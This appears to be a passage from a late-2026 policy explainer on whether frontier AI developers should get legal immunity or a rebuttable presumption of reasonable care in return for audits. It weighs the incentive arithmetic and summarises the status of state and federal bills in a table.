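Leading developers can pay much more than $1 billion in damages, but they also face much more expensive precautions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a precaution cost $1 billion and cut the risk of a disaster too large for the developer to pay for from 2% to 1%, offering protection from lawsuits in return for the precaution would change the behaviour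 of developers that could pay between $50 billion and $100 billion. The argument for protection is therefore strongest for costly precautions against disasters that would bankrupt a developer, and the offer works only if the auditor insists on the precaution.

Protection might also encourage developers and auditors to be honest. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos would help the hospital in court, and a frank audit report would help it more. A developer worried about lawsuits may ask its auditors to put less in writing. Legislators could address this more narrowly by letting victims sue but limiting how they use audit reports in court, as the Federal Rules of Evidence limit the use of repairs made after an injury.

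The strongest argument against immunity is that a government can require audits without offering it. Illinois will require them from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would do so nationally. If developers have to let auditors in anyway, the public gets nothing in return for giving up its right to sue. Immunity makes more sense as a reward for joining a voluntary scheme, and only if legislators cannot pass a compulsory one.

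A presumption that an approved developer took reasonable care is a compromise, and its effect depends on how hard it is to rebut. In the invented example, if the presumption cut the chance that a victim sues and wins from 100% to 60%, the richest developer would still save $12 million by buying the monitoring. At 40%, it would save only $8 million, which is too little to justify buying it. A weak presumption could reward cooperation without doing much damage, but one that victims could rarely rebut would effectively be immunity.

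### Where the proposals stand

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December.

| Proposal | Effect on a victim's lawsuit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would block many claims over catastrophic harm | Returned to committee in May, and lawmakers passed a different bill |
| California certification bill | Would have blocked claims against certified developers | Failed |
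| Connecticut pilot | Certification helps the company but does not block the claim | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | No protection for developers | Introduced in the House in July |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Unclear, since pre-emption might reach injury claims | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Meant to leave state injury claims alone | Shared with a few congressional offices |
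| Future of Life Institute bills | Would make claims easier to win | Model texts for legislators to adopt |
| Amodei's outline | No protection for developers | Principles only |

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and AI risk, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But Trump has suggested that existing law is enough. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

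Some Democrats want developers to face more liability. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that in September Representative Ro Khanna called for mandatory liability and criminal penalties for developers whose AI breaks the law. A federal shield therefore looks unlikely to pass as a standalone bill. It is more likely to appear as a pre-emption clause in a larger bill, to win Republican votes or the president's signature. Cimino said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not limit regulation by the states or the federal government.

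States can act without waiting for the federal government, and Lau and colleagues expect they may move faster. They could adopt the Future of Life Institute's bills or another version of the Illinois shield. A state that chose the shield would make its own residents give up their claims, but the developer could still be sued almost everywhere else.
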